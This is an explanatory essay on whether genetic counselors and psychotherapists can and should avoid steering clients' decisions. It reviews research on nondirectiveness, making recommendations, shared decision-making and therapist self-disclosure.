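In *Patient and Therapist Values in Psychotherapy* (1992), Timothy Kelly and Hans Strupp studied 36 pairs of patients and therapists. Patients improved most when their values were moderately similar to their therapist's, and less when the values were very close or far apart. *Values in Psychotherapy*, a 1996 review, also concluded that good outcomes go with similar but not identical values. These findings complicate the simplest account, that patients get better by becoming like their therapists. Therapists may still influence patients' values, since two people who start with moderately similar values can move closer. The research makes it plausible that therapists affect what their clients value, but the samples are small and none of the studies separates influence from recovery and matching.

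### What the offer of a test implies

A counselor also influences a couple by telling them that a test exists. Angus Clarke made this the center of his attack on nondirectiveness in *Is Non-directive Genetic Counselling Possible?* (*The Lancet*, 1991). He argued that offering prenatal diagnosis implies a recommendation to accept it, and that accepting implies ending the pregnancy if the result is abnormal, because otherwise there would be little reason to test.

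The claim about accepting is more convincing. Health services don't usually offer procedures they think are pointless, so a patient can reasonably infer from the offer that somebody considers the test worth having. The further claim about abortion is weaker, because some women who would never end a pregnancy want the result so that they can prepare, like the 42-year-old in the questionnaire for Polish geneticists. Clarke may still be right about the way many patients understand the offer, particularly if the clinic describes testing at length and hardly mentions life with the condition.

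The counselor can do little to reduce the influence of offering a test by keeping her opinions to herself, since the health service decided to offer it before she met the patient. Not mentioning the test would also influence patients, by steering them away from it and denying them an option they might want. The most she can do is tell patients that many people decline the test, and describe what happens if a patient declines.

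According to Pearce's *Medical Work or Counselling Work?* (2004), Clarke also feared that services would measure their success by the number of affected pregnancies that ended in abortion, which could lead to what he called "eugenics by default". He wanted to keep genetic counseling separate from public health policy. The philosopher Ruth Chadwick agreed that abortions were the wrong measure, but thought that geneticists couldn't avoid affecting how common genetic diseases are. She considered this acceptable if the public understood it and could choose freely. Clarke replied that developing treatments and supporting families, for example, can reduce the suffering that genetic disorders cause without reducing the number of people born with them.

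### Counting advice in 131 consultations

Kessler complained in *Psychological aspects of genetic counseling. VII. Thoughts on directiveness* that nobody knew much about what counselors did in practice, as opposed to what they claimed to do. Five years later, in *Nondirectiveness in genetic counseling*, Michie, Bron and colleagues (1997) compared transcripts of 131 consultations with 11 counselors to what the counselors and their clients said about how directive the counselors were.

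The transcript measure counted three kinds of statement. An average consultation contained 5.8 statements that gave advice, 5.8 that evaluated the client's behavior, thoughts or emotions, and 1.7 that selectively reinforced them. The raters' agreement was satisfactory, with a kappa of .63 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they still disagreed about a fair number of statements.

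None of the 11 counselors described their style as "not at all" directive. Half of the clients who faced a decision felt that the counselor had steered them. The researchers concluded that genetic counseling was not uniformly nondirective, whether judged by the counselors, the clients or the rating scale.

Averages like this are easy to overinterpret. Thirteen statements could be a small part of a long conversation, and the definition seems broad enough to include advice to tell a sister about her risk as well as advice to end a pregnancy. Longer consultations scored as more directive, perhaps because they had room for more statements of every kind. Counselors who had received counseling training were more likely to make evaluative statements, but they may more often comfort people with remarks like "You're coping well," which express a view about a client's emotions, so the finding need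 not mean that their training failed.

Surprisingly, the three measures weren't associated with one another. Clients whose counselors gave more advice were no more likely to feel steered, and the counselors' descriptions of themselves didn't match either the transcripts or the clients' impressions. One possible reason is that there were only 11 counselors and they described themselves in similar terms, which left little variation to compare. The measures may also pick up different things. A client might feel steered by a frown, which a transcript doesn't record, or by a one-sided choice of facts or the implication of offering a test, which the count of advice and evaluation would miss. Unwelcome facts may also make a client feel steered, even if the counselor presented them fairly.

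None of the measures was related to the clients' anxiety, their satisfaction with the information or whether the consultation met their expectations. So Michie and colleagues found no sign that directive counseling hurt or helped clients in these respects. The result also makes it risky to judge directiveness from any one source. For example, knowing whether a counselor gave advice isn't enough to tell whether she left the client free to decide.

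*The standard of neutrality during genetic counseling* (1997) found that most counselors were clearly trying to be neutral but that some didn't always succeed. These counselors went beyond what the client had come to discuss, implied their own opinions, ignored objections or told clients what to do. Counselors could stop doing at least the last two, so the argument that neutrality is impossible doesn't excuse them.

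### What silence gives away

Withholding an opinion can itself reveal the opinion. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that half of all counselors oppose a certain test and half support it. Opponents worry about seeming to pressure people and tell clients what they think only 10% of the time, whereas supporters do so 60% of the time. In a group of 100 counselors, the numbers would be as follows:

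| View of the test | States the view | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 opponents | 5 | 45 |
| 50 supporters | 30 | 20 |

Of the 65 silent counselors, 45 oppose the test. A client who knows these habits should therefore estimate a 45/65, or about 69%, chance that a silent counselor opposes it. Before the counselor kept quiet, the client's estimate would have been 50%.

The inference works because opponents and supporters stay silent at different rates. If every counselor always stayed silent, the probability would remain 50%. It would also remain 50% if opponents and supporters each spoke up 30% of the time, because 35 counselors on each side would stay silent. Silence hides a counselor's view only if her decision to stay silent doesn't depend on that view. If she speaks when she approves and stays silent when she doesn't, her clients may learn to infer her disapproval from her silence.

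A client learns very little from a counselor's silence when a strong professional norm keeps nearly all counselors from sharing their opinions. Only about 5% of the counselors in Greve and colleagues' survey expected to share personal opinions. Suppose that counselors are evenly divided about a test, that 5% of them share their opinion, and that all of those who do so support the test. The probability that a silent counselor opposes the test is then about 53%, compared with 50% for counselors overall.

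But clients don't have survey data, and may compare a practitioner's silence on one subject with what he or she has said about others. The man who is thinking of leaving his wife may remember that his therapist was enthusiastic about his plan to change jobs. If the therapist now has nothing to say, the man will probably suspect disapproval. If he is wrong, the silence has influenced him by giving him a false idea of the therapist's opinion. A therapist can reduce this risk by explaining early on that he doesn't give opinions on such decisions, and then keeping to the rule even when he approves.

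### Less influence, and influence of a different kind

Defenders of nondirectiveness can accept most of this and still deny that the norm is pointless, partly because influence comes in degrees. In *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), Clifford Geertz repeats the economist Robert Solow's remark that giving up on objectivity because nobody can be perfectly objective is like performing surgery in a sewer because no operating room is perfectly free of germs.

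Researchers have measured how directive practitioners are since the 1940s. Bozarth and colleagues describe a 1943 study by Porter in which judges reliably placed counselors on a continuum from directive to nondirective, and a 1945 study by Snyder of 48 interviews in which the therapists were consistently nondirective. More recently, *Development of the therapeutic language coding system (SICOLENTE)* compared Rogers with Fritz Perls, a founder of Gestalt therapy, and the cognitive therapist Albert Ellis. Rogers gave significantly more support than either, and Perls introduced more new information than Rogers did. These studies rated what therapists said, so they can't establish how much each therapist affected a client's choices, but a therapist who suggests fewer new ideas does make less use of one means of influence.

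The consultations that Michie and colleagues studied also suggest that counselors could have avoided some of their influence. Counselors were more likely to give advice to clients of lower socioeconomic status and to clients they saw as highly concerned. Worried clients may have asked for more advice. But if counselors assumed that poorer clients needed to be told what to do, they could have changed that habit, even if no one can present facts without some influence. Kessler suggested another avoidable cause when he wrote that directiveness sometimes comes from poor interviewing skills.

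Another reply is that an ideal can guide conduct even if nobody reaches it. Wolff and Jung take this view in *Nondirectiveness and genetic counseling*. Drawing on a psychoanalytic author, they describe aspects of the therapist's stance as options that a therapist "can more or less approach", not objectives to achieve in every circumstance. They see counseling as a process of influence that everyone involved wants, and think it should stay focused on the client's experience.

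However, getting closer to an ideal in one respect can take a practitioner further from it overall. A geneticist who describes cystic fibrosis too bleakly doesn't become more nondirective by also hiding his opinion of it, because knowing his opinion might have put the couple on guard. Practitioners may also be harmed by claiming an ideal that their job doesn't allow. After interviewing counselors and clients and studying recorded consultations in England, Pearce concluded that genetic counseling was primarily medical work and that clients wanted it to be. In her view, having to do medical tasks in an official counseling role created tensions that were unfair and impractical for the professionals.

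The strongest defense of nondirectiveness relies on Kessler's distinction between influencing how clients think and influencing what they do. Suppose a counselor asks a couple to imagine both an ordinary week with an affected child and how they would feel a year after ending the pregnancy. Her questions may well change their decision, but if she would have asked them whichever way the couple was leaning, she isn't using them to get the decision she wants. If she asks only about the ordinary week, and only when couples seem ready to have an abortion, she is steering them toward continuing the pregnancy.

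Truax's findings look less damaging to Rogers in this light. Insight and a clear focus on one's problems are ways of thinking, and a client can have both and still decide either to stay married or to leave. Responding more favorably to a client who talks like the therapist is harder to defend, because it seems to reward imitation.

It isn't always easy to influence how a client thinks without influencing what the client decides. A therapist who keeps asking a man considering leaving his wife what he wants, and never what he owes her, may believe he is teaching a method of reflection, but his questions favor leaving. The therapist can detect some of this bias by asking whether the same questions would have suited a man who was leaning toward staying. A therapist who finds it obvious that people should follow their own desires may not think to check, and so may never notice the bias.

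The impossibility argument refutes a strict version of nondirectiveness, in which the practitioner has no effect on the decision. Some people hold this version, including most of the Polish geneticists who wrote definitions for Chańska and Grunt-Mejer. The argument doesn't refute the norm that a practitioner shouldn't guide clients toward an outcome she has chosen, because she can influence a couple in many ways without trying to get them to have the test. Nor does it justify recommending the test, since the influence she can't avoid is no reason to add more. But it does mean that a counselor who gave only the "44%" figure can't disclaim all responsibility for the couple's decision by pointing out that she never told them her opinion.

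## Whether genetic counselors should make recommendations

Even if a counselor can avoid guiding clients toward an outcome she has chosen, she may be wrong to avoid it. Eichinger and colleagues interviewed a German geneticist who is very nondirective with parents when a diagnosis probably wouldn't lead to treatment for their child. The geneticist said that such a child mostly needs support and loving parents, and misses little if the parents decline the test. But when a child with a metabolic abnormality is on the ward, the geneticist compares the genetic test to an X-ray and tells the parents that it "must be done."

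Several interviewees thought that counselors should be strictly nondirective about ending a pregnancy, and some allowed no exceptions in any consultation. Critics of nondirectiveness also disagree with one another about which consultations call for a recommendation and what should replace nondirectiveness in them.

### When the result changes the treatment

The case for making recommendations is clearest for phenylketonuria, a metabolic disease that many countries screen newborns for. A baby with the disease can't properly break down phenylalanine, which most protein contains, so it builds up and damages the brain. A special diet prevents most of the damage if it starts early enough. A counselor can safely assume that the parents want to protect their child's brain, and she knows much better than they do how soon the damage begins, so she can tell them to start the diet without first exploring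 their attitudes to intellectual disability.

Geneticists used to have few treatments to offer, but genetic test results now guide care for some cancers, heart conditions and muscle diseases. In *An Ethical Framework for Genetic Counseling in the Genomic Era*, Jamal, Schupmann and Berkman (2019) asked how far this change allows counselors to go in telling patients what they should do. They would weigh respect for autonomy against doing good and avoiding harm. In an interview with NSGC Perspectives, Leila Jamal said that counselors shouldn't be shy about their expertise when it is relevant and a recommendation is clearly in the patient's interest. She also mentioned the counselor's role, the relationship with the patient and the patient's family as considerations.

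Suppose a woman learns that she carries a harmful variant of BRCA1, which greatly raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The counselor would start with the evidence on how screening and preventive surgery have worked for similar women. The counselor's role limits what she can recommend, since a surgeon has to judge whether the woman is fit for an operation. The counselor's relationship with the woman affects whether advice will feel like help or pressure. The family matters because a sister has about a 50% chance of carrying the same variant and could act on the knowledge, which is a good reason to recommend telling her.

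Jamal stressed that patients don't have to follow a recommendation. She also thought the framework would help when clinicians order inappropriate tests or patients face too many options, so a counselor may recommend skipping a test.

The existence of a treatment doesn't always justify recommending it. The evidence may show that surgery lowers a woman's cancer risk more than screening does, but she may still prefer screening because she doesn't want to lose her breasts. The counselor can firmly recommend doing something about the risk, but has less reason to insist on the operation. In its ethics guidance, the American Medical Association tells physicians not to encourage genetic testing unless an effective therapy is available. This doesn't imply that they should encourage every test that could lead to treatment.

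Counselors may also have a financial reason to recommend a test. In Chańska and Grunt-Mejer's survey of 35 Polish geneticists, those working for commercial organizations were more likely to accept directiveness in some situations. The survey is too small to show that money explains the difference. But Kristoffersson and Johansson-Soller (2024), in *Pregnancy Planning and Genetic Testing*, warn that companies selling tests to prospective parents often give them information slanted toward the benefits. A counselor whose employer sells the test should at least disclose that before recommending it.

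Counselors can recommend without applying much pressure by using motivational interviewing, in which a practitioner draws out a client's own reasons for changing. *Motivational interviewing for genetic counseling* (2022) proposes using it both when counselors have grounds to persuade and when the options are evenly balanced. A counselor could ask the woman with the BRCA1 variant why she is reluctant to tell her sister and what good telling her might do, then build on her answers. The article does not define the boundary between persuasive counseling and medical advice. It also notes that the case for persuasion may depend on how much weight psychological benefits get, which matters for tests that lead to no treatment.

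### Clients who ask for help

Another objection is that nondirectiveness abandons clients when they most need help. One of Eichinger's interviewees called it "cruel for the patient." Another said that ending a pregnancy is a much larger decision than having a knee operation, and that patients are overwhelmed by having to make it. Clients may also take neutrality as a bad sign. *Perception of risk in genetic counseling* (Shiloh and Saxe, 1989) found that clients who thought their counselor was more neutral judged their own risk to be higher, whatever the actual risk. The paper suggested that clients might suspect a neutral counselor of hiding bad news.

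*‘It’s a nightmare’*, a 2023 article from the same German and Swiss interview project, reports that parents often asked geneticists, "What would you do?" Some geneticists never answered. Others answered reluctantly when parents seemed very helpless because of limited understanding, language problems or time pressure. This is kind, but it means geneticists advise the parents who are probably least able to question the advice, and refuse confident parents who may want it just as much.

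A counselor who refuses to advise can still steer the patient. *A balancing act* (Scott, Watermeyer and Wessels, 2023) analyzes a South African consultation with a 43-year-old woman who was 20 weeks pregnant. She had ended an earlier pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, and her first amniocentesis had failed because the sample was poor. The counselor told her that a clear scan had reduced the risk of Down syndrome to 1 in 5,000, and called this "very very very small." When the woman said she wanted a second amniocentesis, the counselor repeated her words in a rising tone. The researchers think this revealed the counselor's unstated preference against the test. The woman also asked for advice, which is common in South Africa, where patients tend to defer to health professionals.

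The counselor may have had a good argument that she didn't feel free to make. Suppose amniocentesis causes a miscarriage in 1 of 500 pregnancies. If 5,000 women with this woman's risk had the test, it would detect about one case of Down syndrome and cause about ten miscarriages. On those figures alone, the test makes sense only for a woman who minds an undetected case about ten times as much as a miscarriage. This woman might have felt that way, or she might have badly wanted certainty after her earlier pregnancy. A counselor who explained the comparison and said, "That's why I'd hesitate," would have given the woman an argument she could disagree with.

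Defenders of nondirectiveness reply that counselors can help a great deal without recommending anything. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* (Doheny, Dimond and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of help in 21 consultations in England and Wales with 15 people at risk of Huntington's disease. This incurable disease gradually damages movement, thinking and mood, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene variant that causes it. A test can show whether healthy people carry the variant, but the result makes little difference to their medical care.

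The counselors seem to have helped all three patients think through their decisions. They asked what patients would do with the result. Sandra had already traveled, changed profession and moved to an area she liked, partly because she might become ill. Richard hoped that bad news would push him to live more fully, but joked about turning up to work drunk. His counselor talked with him about how work might keep him from brooding. Harry's counselor asked whether his friends' opinions made it harder to feel that the decision was his own.

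The questions could also work as an exam, because patients couldn't get the test without a clinical geneticist's support and had to explain themselves to someone with power over the outcome. Kate, who was under 18, said that a positive result would give her more reason to live her life while she could. The counselor asked whether she could do that anyway. Kate agreed that she could, which left her saying only that she wanted to know. Doheny and colleagues think counselors should sometimes help patients like Kate put their reasons more convincingly. That would be supportive, but a counselor who supplies the reasons can't be sure they are the patient's own.

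The researchers call it unusual that all but one of the 15 patients went on to take the test, and the counselors were unusually reflective about their work. Still, the consultations are good evidence that a counselor can withhold a recommendation without abandoning the client. But consultations like these don't help a client who has answered all the questions, remains undecided, and wants to know what an experienced person would advise.

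### Choices the counselor thinks are wrong

In his 1993 essay *Neutrality is not morality*, Caplan objects to treating every choice as morally acceptable. His objection counts only against value neutrality, and leaves open whether a counselor who thinks a choice is wrong should ever tell the client. One geneticist Eichinger interviewed does tell a patient who wants to end a pregnancy for reasons the geneticist finds ethically unjustified. The difficulty is that geneticists disagree about abortion, so whether a patient hears a moral objection depends on which geneticist she happens to see.

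*Ableism is a value* (2026) appeals to the profession's values rather than the individual counselor's. In 2024 the US National Society of Genetic Counselors (NSGC) issued a position statement denouncing ableism, the attitude that disabled people's lives are worth less. The article argues that counselors can't act on that commitment under the profession's main model of practice, the reciprocal-engagement model, in which they educate patients and support patients' values and self-esteem. The model treats ableism as a lack of information, whereas the article describes it as a value system that facts alone often don't change.

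If a couple says that nobody with Down syndrome could have a good life, a counselor following the model would give them accurate information about the condition. If they did not change their minds, she would help them act on their opinion and so, according to the article, tacitly endorse it. The article recommends that counselors develop a "rhetorical mode," in which they state the profession's position against ableism and invite patients to think about what disability means to them.

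The article is right that a patient can know all the facts and still be prejudiced. But a decision to end a pregnancy is poor evidence of prejudice, because a couple may decide this when they have no money, no relatives nearby and another child who needs constant care. If the counselor discusses ableism only with couples who are leaning toward abortion, she is pushing them in one direction, even if she calls it deliberation.

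Some clinicians in China have pushed patients in the opposite direction, also out of concern for families. *Applying and assessing the PEERS model on genetic counseling training in China* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reports on a course for 59 participants in Shanghai. One participant said that families of disabled children got too little social support, so clinicians sometimes told patients it would be better not to raise such a child. The American article and the Chinese clinician both give moral reasons for influencing patients. A patient who shares neither set of reasons is better off with a counselor who doesn't press her own moral views.

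Mary White's dialogue model lets counselors raise moral questions without prescribing an answer. In *"Respect for Autonomy" in Genetic Counseling* (1997), she made counselors responsible for ensuring that clients decide carefully. She defined a good decision as one in which the client's values and goals are in equilibrium, and proposed identifying them through authenticity, effective deliberation and moral reflection. Roughly, the counselor would ask whether a choice fits the life the client wants, whether the client has compared the alternatives and their consequences, and whether the client accepts the moral principles behind the choice.

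Suppose a couple wants to abort a female fetus because they prefer a son. The counselor could ask how they would explain the decision to a daughter they already have. They might reconsider, or find that they were giving in to a grandparent's wishes. But if they calmly reaffirmed the preference, the counselor would have no verdict to deliver under the dialogue model. A couple can hold a prejudice consistently, so equilibrium doesn't guarantee the result hoped for in *Ableism is a value*. White in effect accepted this limit by giving counselors only limited accountability for what clients decide.

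### Decisions that involve the family

Other critics object to the idea of a client who decides alone. Mariya Al Hinai, the counselor in Oman who proposed a guided nondirective approach, recalls in NSGC Perspectives a friend who explained her habit of consulting experts by quoting a Qur'anic verse that tells people to ask those who know. The friend saw asking for guidance as a way of using her autonomy, since she had chosen whom to trust. Al Hinai also cites a 2025 article by Almarri and colleagues that describes practitioners in the United Arab Emirates as often semi-directive.

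Individualism can cause problems in Britain too. Rebecca, a young woman in the Huntington's study, came to the clinic with her mother and her two small children. She said she wanted the test partly for the children, and that her father's decline was on her mind. The counselor told her that for some years the result would mainly concern her, and the clinic recommended more counseling before the test. Doheny and colleagues think it plausible that her relatives depended on her and needed to plan for a future without her. If so, the counselor treated a family reason as a sign that she hadn't thought enough about herself. Repeated appointments also cost another patient, John, £60 in one week.

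However, the norm requires only that the client make her own decision, which may be to follow her family or a religious authority. Counselors also can't infer from her religion what she wants. In one role-play on the Shanghai course, a physician played a Muslim woman whose fetus had a serious chromosomal disorder. The trainee counseling her assumed that she would never end the pregnancy, so he comforted her and gave her little detail. Afterward, still in character, the physician complained that he hadn't discussed her faith, which was what she needed help with.

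Al Hinai's proposal avoids this mistake, because the counselor asks instead of assuming. It also departs less from individual autonomy than it first appears to. Suppose a husband's parents want a prenatal test and the pregnant woman doesn't. A counselor who follows Al Hinai would presumably help her think about what she owes them, but would still base any guidance on what matters to her.

### Sharing the decision, or dropping the word

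Elwyn, Gray and Clarke (2000), in *Shared decision making and non-directiveness in genetic counselling*, looked to shared decision-making, a model that doctors in other fields were adopting. In most of medicine, the model gave patients a larger part in decisions that doctors used to make, but in genetics it gives the professional a larger part.

Elwyn and other colleagues later divided the process into "choice talk," "option talk" and "decision talk." The counselor would first tell Katie, the imaginary patient who hesitates over amniocentesis, that she has a real choice and offer to help her make it. She would then compare having the test with not having it, including the risk of miscarriage. Finally, she would ask what matters most to Katie and help her decide, perhaps by saying which option seems to fit. A strictly nondirective counselor would usually let Katie judge which option fits.

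Doheny and colleagues think shared decision-making works best when the options are medically balanced, and that nondirectiveness suits the Huntington's test better. One reason they give is that the result affects the patient profoundly and the counselor hardly at all, but the same is true of most surgery, where doctors still share decisions. Their other reason, that saying yes and saying no have very different consequences, is more convincing. A person who declines the test can still take it later, but can't unlearn the result once they have it.

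In a 2003 article, the genetic counselor Jon Weil proposed that the profession stop using "nondirectiveness" as its guiding principle. He wanted to keep two of its practices, giving balanced information and not imposing the counselor's views, and to put more emphasis on clients' psychological and social needs. Under Weil's proposal, a counselor could challenge a client or suggest a course of action without first having to show that this was nondirective.

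Counselors debated the idea at a workshop that year. *The relationship of nondirectiveness to genetic counseling* (Weil, Ormond and colleagues, 2006) reports arguments on both sides and support for varying the approach with the client's needs and the clinical situation. Participants also described difficulty adapting their training to their jobs. Anxious clients can learn in advance from the word "nondirectiveness" that the counselor won't decide for them, which Weil's substitute might not convey.

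American professional standards are compatible with much of Weil's proposal. Under the NSGC code published in 2018, counselors should respect clients' autonomy and enable them to make informed decisions free of coercion. The 2019 competencies for graduates of accredited North American programs also call for noncoercive decisions based on the client's values. If coercion means pressure or deception, as Kessler thought, a counselor could recommend amniocentesis to Katie and still meet both standards.

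Other countries still use the older term, including Germany and Switzerland in their laws on genetic testing. Scott and colleagues report that South Africa's health professions council and genetic counselors' association both explicitly call for nondirective counseling. *Non-directivity as a guiding category in human genetic counselling* compares German professional guidelines from 1996, 2007 and 2011 and finds growing acceptance of the approach while American counselors were questioning it.

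### Why ending a pregnancy is different

A counselor can recommend the diet for phenylketonuria because she can assume she knows the parents' goal. She can't assume this with a couple whose fetus has Down syndrome. They may think that abortion is wrong, or that it would be wrong to have a child who might need care after they die. She can tell them how other families have fared, but that doesn't settle what this couple should value. Jamal's condition that a recommendation be clearly in the patient's interest is therefore hard to meet. If she recommends an abortion and the couple regret it, they can't reverse it, and she won't live with the consequences. The history of eugenics is another reason for caution.

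Eichinger and colleagues accept this defense, but they want geneticists to give recommendations when a test can guide treatment. They would keep nondirectiveness for decisions about reproduction and for predictive tests when no treatment could improve the patient's outlook before symptoms begin. They add that clients in these situations still need active support.

Experienced counselors know things about raising a disabled child that new parents don't. One Swiss geneticist admitted in an interview to pushing "a bit" when parents planned another pregnancy while their affected child was still small. The geneticist thought the parents didn't realize how much harder the child's care would become. That is a good reason to tell them, or to introduce them to a family with an older child, but it doesn't justify pushing them, because parents who fully understand the difficulties may still want another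 child.

The defense is weaker when a client has explained her priorities and asks which option fits them. Suppose Katie has said she would continue the pregnancy whatever the result and fears a miscarriage more than uncertainty. A counselor who then advises against amniocentesis is applying Katie's values. The counselor could still be mistaken about those values, so she should say which of Katie's statements led to the advice and ask whether she understood them correctly.

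## What happens when therapists disclose something about themselves

Katie will probably see her genetic counselor only once or twice, but the man who is thinking of leaving his wife may see his therapist every week for years. His relationship with the therapist is part of the treatment, so anything the therapist reveals could affect the treatment as well as his decision about his marriage.

When the man asks whether leaving would be wrong, the therapist could reveal an experience, such as "I got divorced at about your age." He could reveal a feeling about the man, such as "I feel as if you want me to give you permission." He could state a moral value, such as that a promise to a spouse matters more than being unhappy. Or, if the man has been complaining about the divorce laws, the therapist could reveal which party he himself votes for.

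Researchers have long distinguished between therapists disclosing their own experiences and disclosing their feelings about the client. McCarthy Veach (2011) credits the distinction to the psychologist Steven Danish, whose course in helping skills she took in the mid-1970s. Danish called statements about the therapist's reactions to the client "self-involving." Researchers now usually treat these statements as part of immediacy, which means talking about the relationship between therapist and client as it unfolds. *Therapist Self-Disclosure and Immediacy* (Hill, Knox and Pinto-Coelho, 2018) defines therapist self-disclosure as a statement that reveals something personal about the therapist's life outside the sessions.

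Most of this research has no separate category for moral and political views. *Chipping Away at the Blank Screen* (Ain, 2008) lists seven types of disclosure: facts, feelings, insight, immediacy, strategies, reassurance and challenge. A therapist who says that adultery is wrong has revealed something personal, but the remark doesn't clearly belong to any of the seven.

### Why the schools made different rules

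Psychoanalysts traditionally wanted the therapist to be a "blank screen" because they needed to see the transference clearly. Suppose a man whose father walked out on the family expects his therapist to be disgusted with him. If the therapist has revealed nothing, the two of them can ask where this expectation came from. If the man knows that the therapist is divorced or disapproves of divorce, it is harder to tell which of his reactions come from his childhood. This argument applies to the therapist's opinions as much as to the therapist's experiences. But more recent relational psychoanalysts think some disclosure can help the treatment.

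Humanistic therapists adopted nearly the opposite rule. The psychologist Sidney Jourard, who according to Ain coined the term "self-disclosure" in 1958, thought that clients benefit when therapists make themselves known. Humanistic therapists believe that a therapist's openness and genuineness help heal the client. But this is a stronger argument against pretending than for telling clients everything. A therapist who says, "I do have an opinion about your marriage, and I'd rather not give it," withholds the opinion without pretending not to have one.

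Feminist therapists, who began developing their approach around 1970, were more concerned with power. A therapist learns a lot about a client, who learns almost nothing about the therapist. If the therapist also claims to be neutral, the client may mistake the therapist's opinions about a wife's duties for clinical knowledge. Many feminist therapists therefore favor telling clients their relevant values, preferably early enough for the client to choose another therapist.

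The feminist argument for therapists disclosing their moral and political views is that those views will influence the treatment anyway. The practical problem is that neither the therapist nor the client may know at the start which values will matter. For example, a man who comes for help with insomnia has no reason to ask about the therapist's views on divorce in the first session.

In practice, the schools now differ less than their theories suggest. Pinto-Coelho (2014), in *Characterizing Therapist Self-Disclosure in Psychodynamic Psychotherapy*, says that therapists of various orientations increasingly agree that careful disclosure can help. More than 90% of therapists say they have disclosed something to a client, although disclosures make up only about 3.5% of their interventions. In her study of 16 clients and nine trainee therapists with a partly psychodynamic approach, judges coded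 185 disclosures. Clients rated their relationship with the therapist as stronger when the disclosures were moderately intimate.

### Experiments with volunteers and with clients

Most experiments suggest that disclosure makes a good impression. *The impact of counselor self-disclosure on clients* (Henretty, Currier and colleagues, 2014) pooled 53 studies that compared counselors who disclosed something with counselors who didn't. On the whole, participants saw the disclosing counselors more favorably and said they would be more willing to reveal things to them.

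Disclosures that revealed a similarity between counselor and client also made participants more willing to return. For example, a counselor might tell a divorcing client about her own divorce. Participants also responded well when a counselor revealed something negative or an experience from outside therapy.

The effect of disclosure varied with the timing and number of disclosures, the kind of session, and whether the researchers were biased for or against disclosure. The average effect therefore partly reflects who ran the experiments. Researchers who favor disclosure may write more appealing examples of it or compare it with an unusually cold refusal to disclose.

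Hill and colleagues note that 94% of the 53 studies were analogue studies, which simulate therapy. In a typical one, a student who isn't a client watches a recording, reads a transcript or takes part in a single session of about ten minutes. The researchers can keep everything the same except the disclosure, so they can be fairly confident that the disclosure caused any difference in the ratings.

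A student who watches a counselor mention her divorce can say whether she seems warm. But he has no marriage at stake, and he won't come back the following week and wonder about her divorce when he should be thinking about his own. Freud feared something like this distraction, which a ten-minute session can't test for.

Barrett and Berman (2001), in *Is psychotherapy more effective when therapists disclose information about themselves?*, ran an experiment in real treatment. They told 18 trainee therapists at a university counseling center to each disclose more than usual to one client and refrain from disclosing to another, for a total of 36 clients. After sessions, clients in the high-disclosure group reported fewer symptoms and liked their therapists more. Hill and colleagues give the effect sizes as d = 0.91 for symptoms and d = 0.94 for liking, so the group averages differed by nearly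 one standard deviation.

These are large effects. If scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen client from the high-disclosure group would have fewer symptoms than one randomly chosen from the other group about 74% of the time.

However, the experiment had no group of clients whose therapists behaved as they normally would. More disclosure may have helped, but restricting ordinary disclosure may also have done harm. A therapist may seem stiff or unfriendly if she can't say whether she has children when a client asks. The therapists also knew which client was supposed to hear more about them, so they may have treated that client differently in other ways. Finally, the disclosures were reciprocal, meaning therapists made them in response to something the client had revealed. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a therapist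 volunteers an opinion.

Similarity seems to matter with real clients too. Levitt, Minami and colleagues (2016), in *How therapist self-disclosure relates to alliance and outcomes*, studied early sessions of 52 pairs of therapists and clients at a university counseling center. Clients had fewer symptoms and interpersonal problems after disclosures that conveyed similarity than after disclosures that conveyed neither similarity nor difference. But the therapists chose what to disclose, and they may find it easier to mention a similarity to a client who is already doing fairly well.

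### What clients and therapists remember

Knox, Hess and colleagues interviewed clients who had been seeing their therapists for about five years on average, and analyzed 13 of the cases in *A Qualitative Analysis of Client Perceptions of the Effects of Helpful Therapist Self-Disclosure* (1997). Each client described a helpful disclosure. One client's therapist had mentioned having trouble arranging transportation because of a disability, and another's had described how coming out as a lesbian affected her relationships with her family.

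Clients typically said that these disclosures gave them a new perspective, reassured them or made the therapist seem more human. But one client who found a disclosure helpful also became wary about the boundaries of the therapy and wondered what she was supposed to know.

These clients were likely to speak well of their therapists. The researchers asked 21 therapists, whom they or their colleagues knew, to invite clients, and 14 agreed. The therapists chose which clients to approach, and all of those clients were still in treatment with no plans to end it, so the study excluded anyone who had quit because their therapist disclosed too much.

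Knox and colleagues also asked about unhelpful disclosures but left the answers out of their analysis, partly because several clients had no real example. Hill and colleagues later included these unpublished data in their review. Eight of the nine clients who described an unhelpful disclosure had reacted negatively to it.

The review covers 21 studies of actual therapy, with 184 cases in total. Five of them, with 99 cases, looked at disclosures about the therapist's life separately from immediacy. The table gives some of their results. Its last column leaves out Barrett and Berman's experiment because that experiment has a surprisingly large effect on the totals.

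| What followed the disclosure | All five studies | Without Barrett and Berman |
|---|---|---|
| Better relationship with the therapist | 63 of 99 (64%) | 28 of 63 (44%) |
| Better mental health or functioning | 45 of 99 (45%) | 10 of 63 (16%) |
| Client gained insight | 29 of 63 (46%) | 29 of 63 (46%) |
| Client had negative feelings or reactions | 19 of 63 (30%) | 19 of 63 (30%) |
| Damaged relationship with the therapist | 10 of 63 (16%) | 10 of 63 (16%) |

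Barrett and Berman's experiment accounts for 35 of the 45 cases of better mental health or functioning. To combine it with the interviews, Hill and colleagues converted each large effect into a count of clients, and treated it as applying to all or nearly all of the experiment's 36 clients. But a large difference between two groups doesn't mean nearly everyone improved, and 18 of the 36 had therapists who were supposed to avoid disclosing. The 16% figure is a better summary of what people said in the other four studies.

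Therapists can't use even the corrected percentages to estimate how likely a disclosure is to go well, because two of the studies asked people for both a helpful and an unhelpful example. That method will produce plenty of both, however rare either is in practice. The interviews are more useful as evidence that both happen, and that a single disclosure can have mixed effects.

Immediacy also has mixed results. In the 15 studies that examined it separately, clients opened up more in 40% of cases, and it was unhelpful overall in 39%. Hill and colleagues report that disclosures about the therapist's life improved the relationship much more often than immediacy did (64% versus 23% in the studies they compared). But their individual counts for immediacy add up to 15 of 22 cases, or 68%, so this difference seems to come from an addition error.

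Some of the immediacy studies also suggest that a therapist could easily mistake a client's deference for progress. In one case study that Hill and colleagues include, the client talked openly about the relationship in 79% of her turns after the therapist had done so, compared with 20% otherwise. She also felt pressured to respond, and sometimes went along out of deference to the therapist's authority. In another study, immediacy worked better with one of a therapist's three clients, and the researchers thought this was because she was more compliant.

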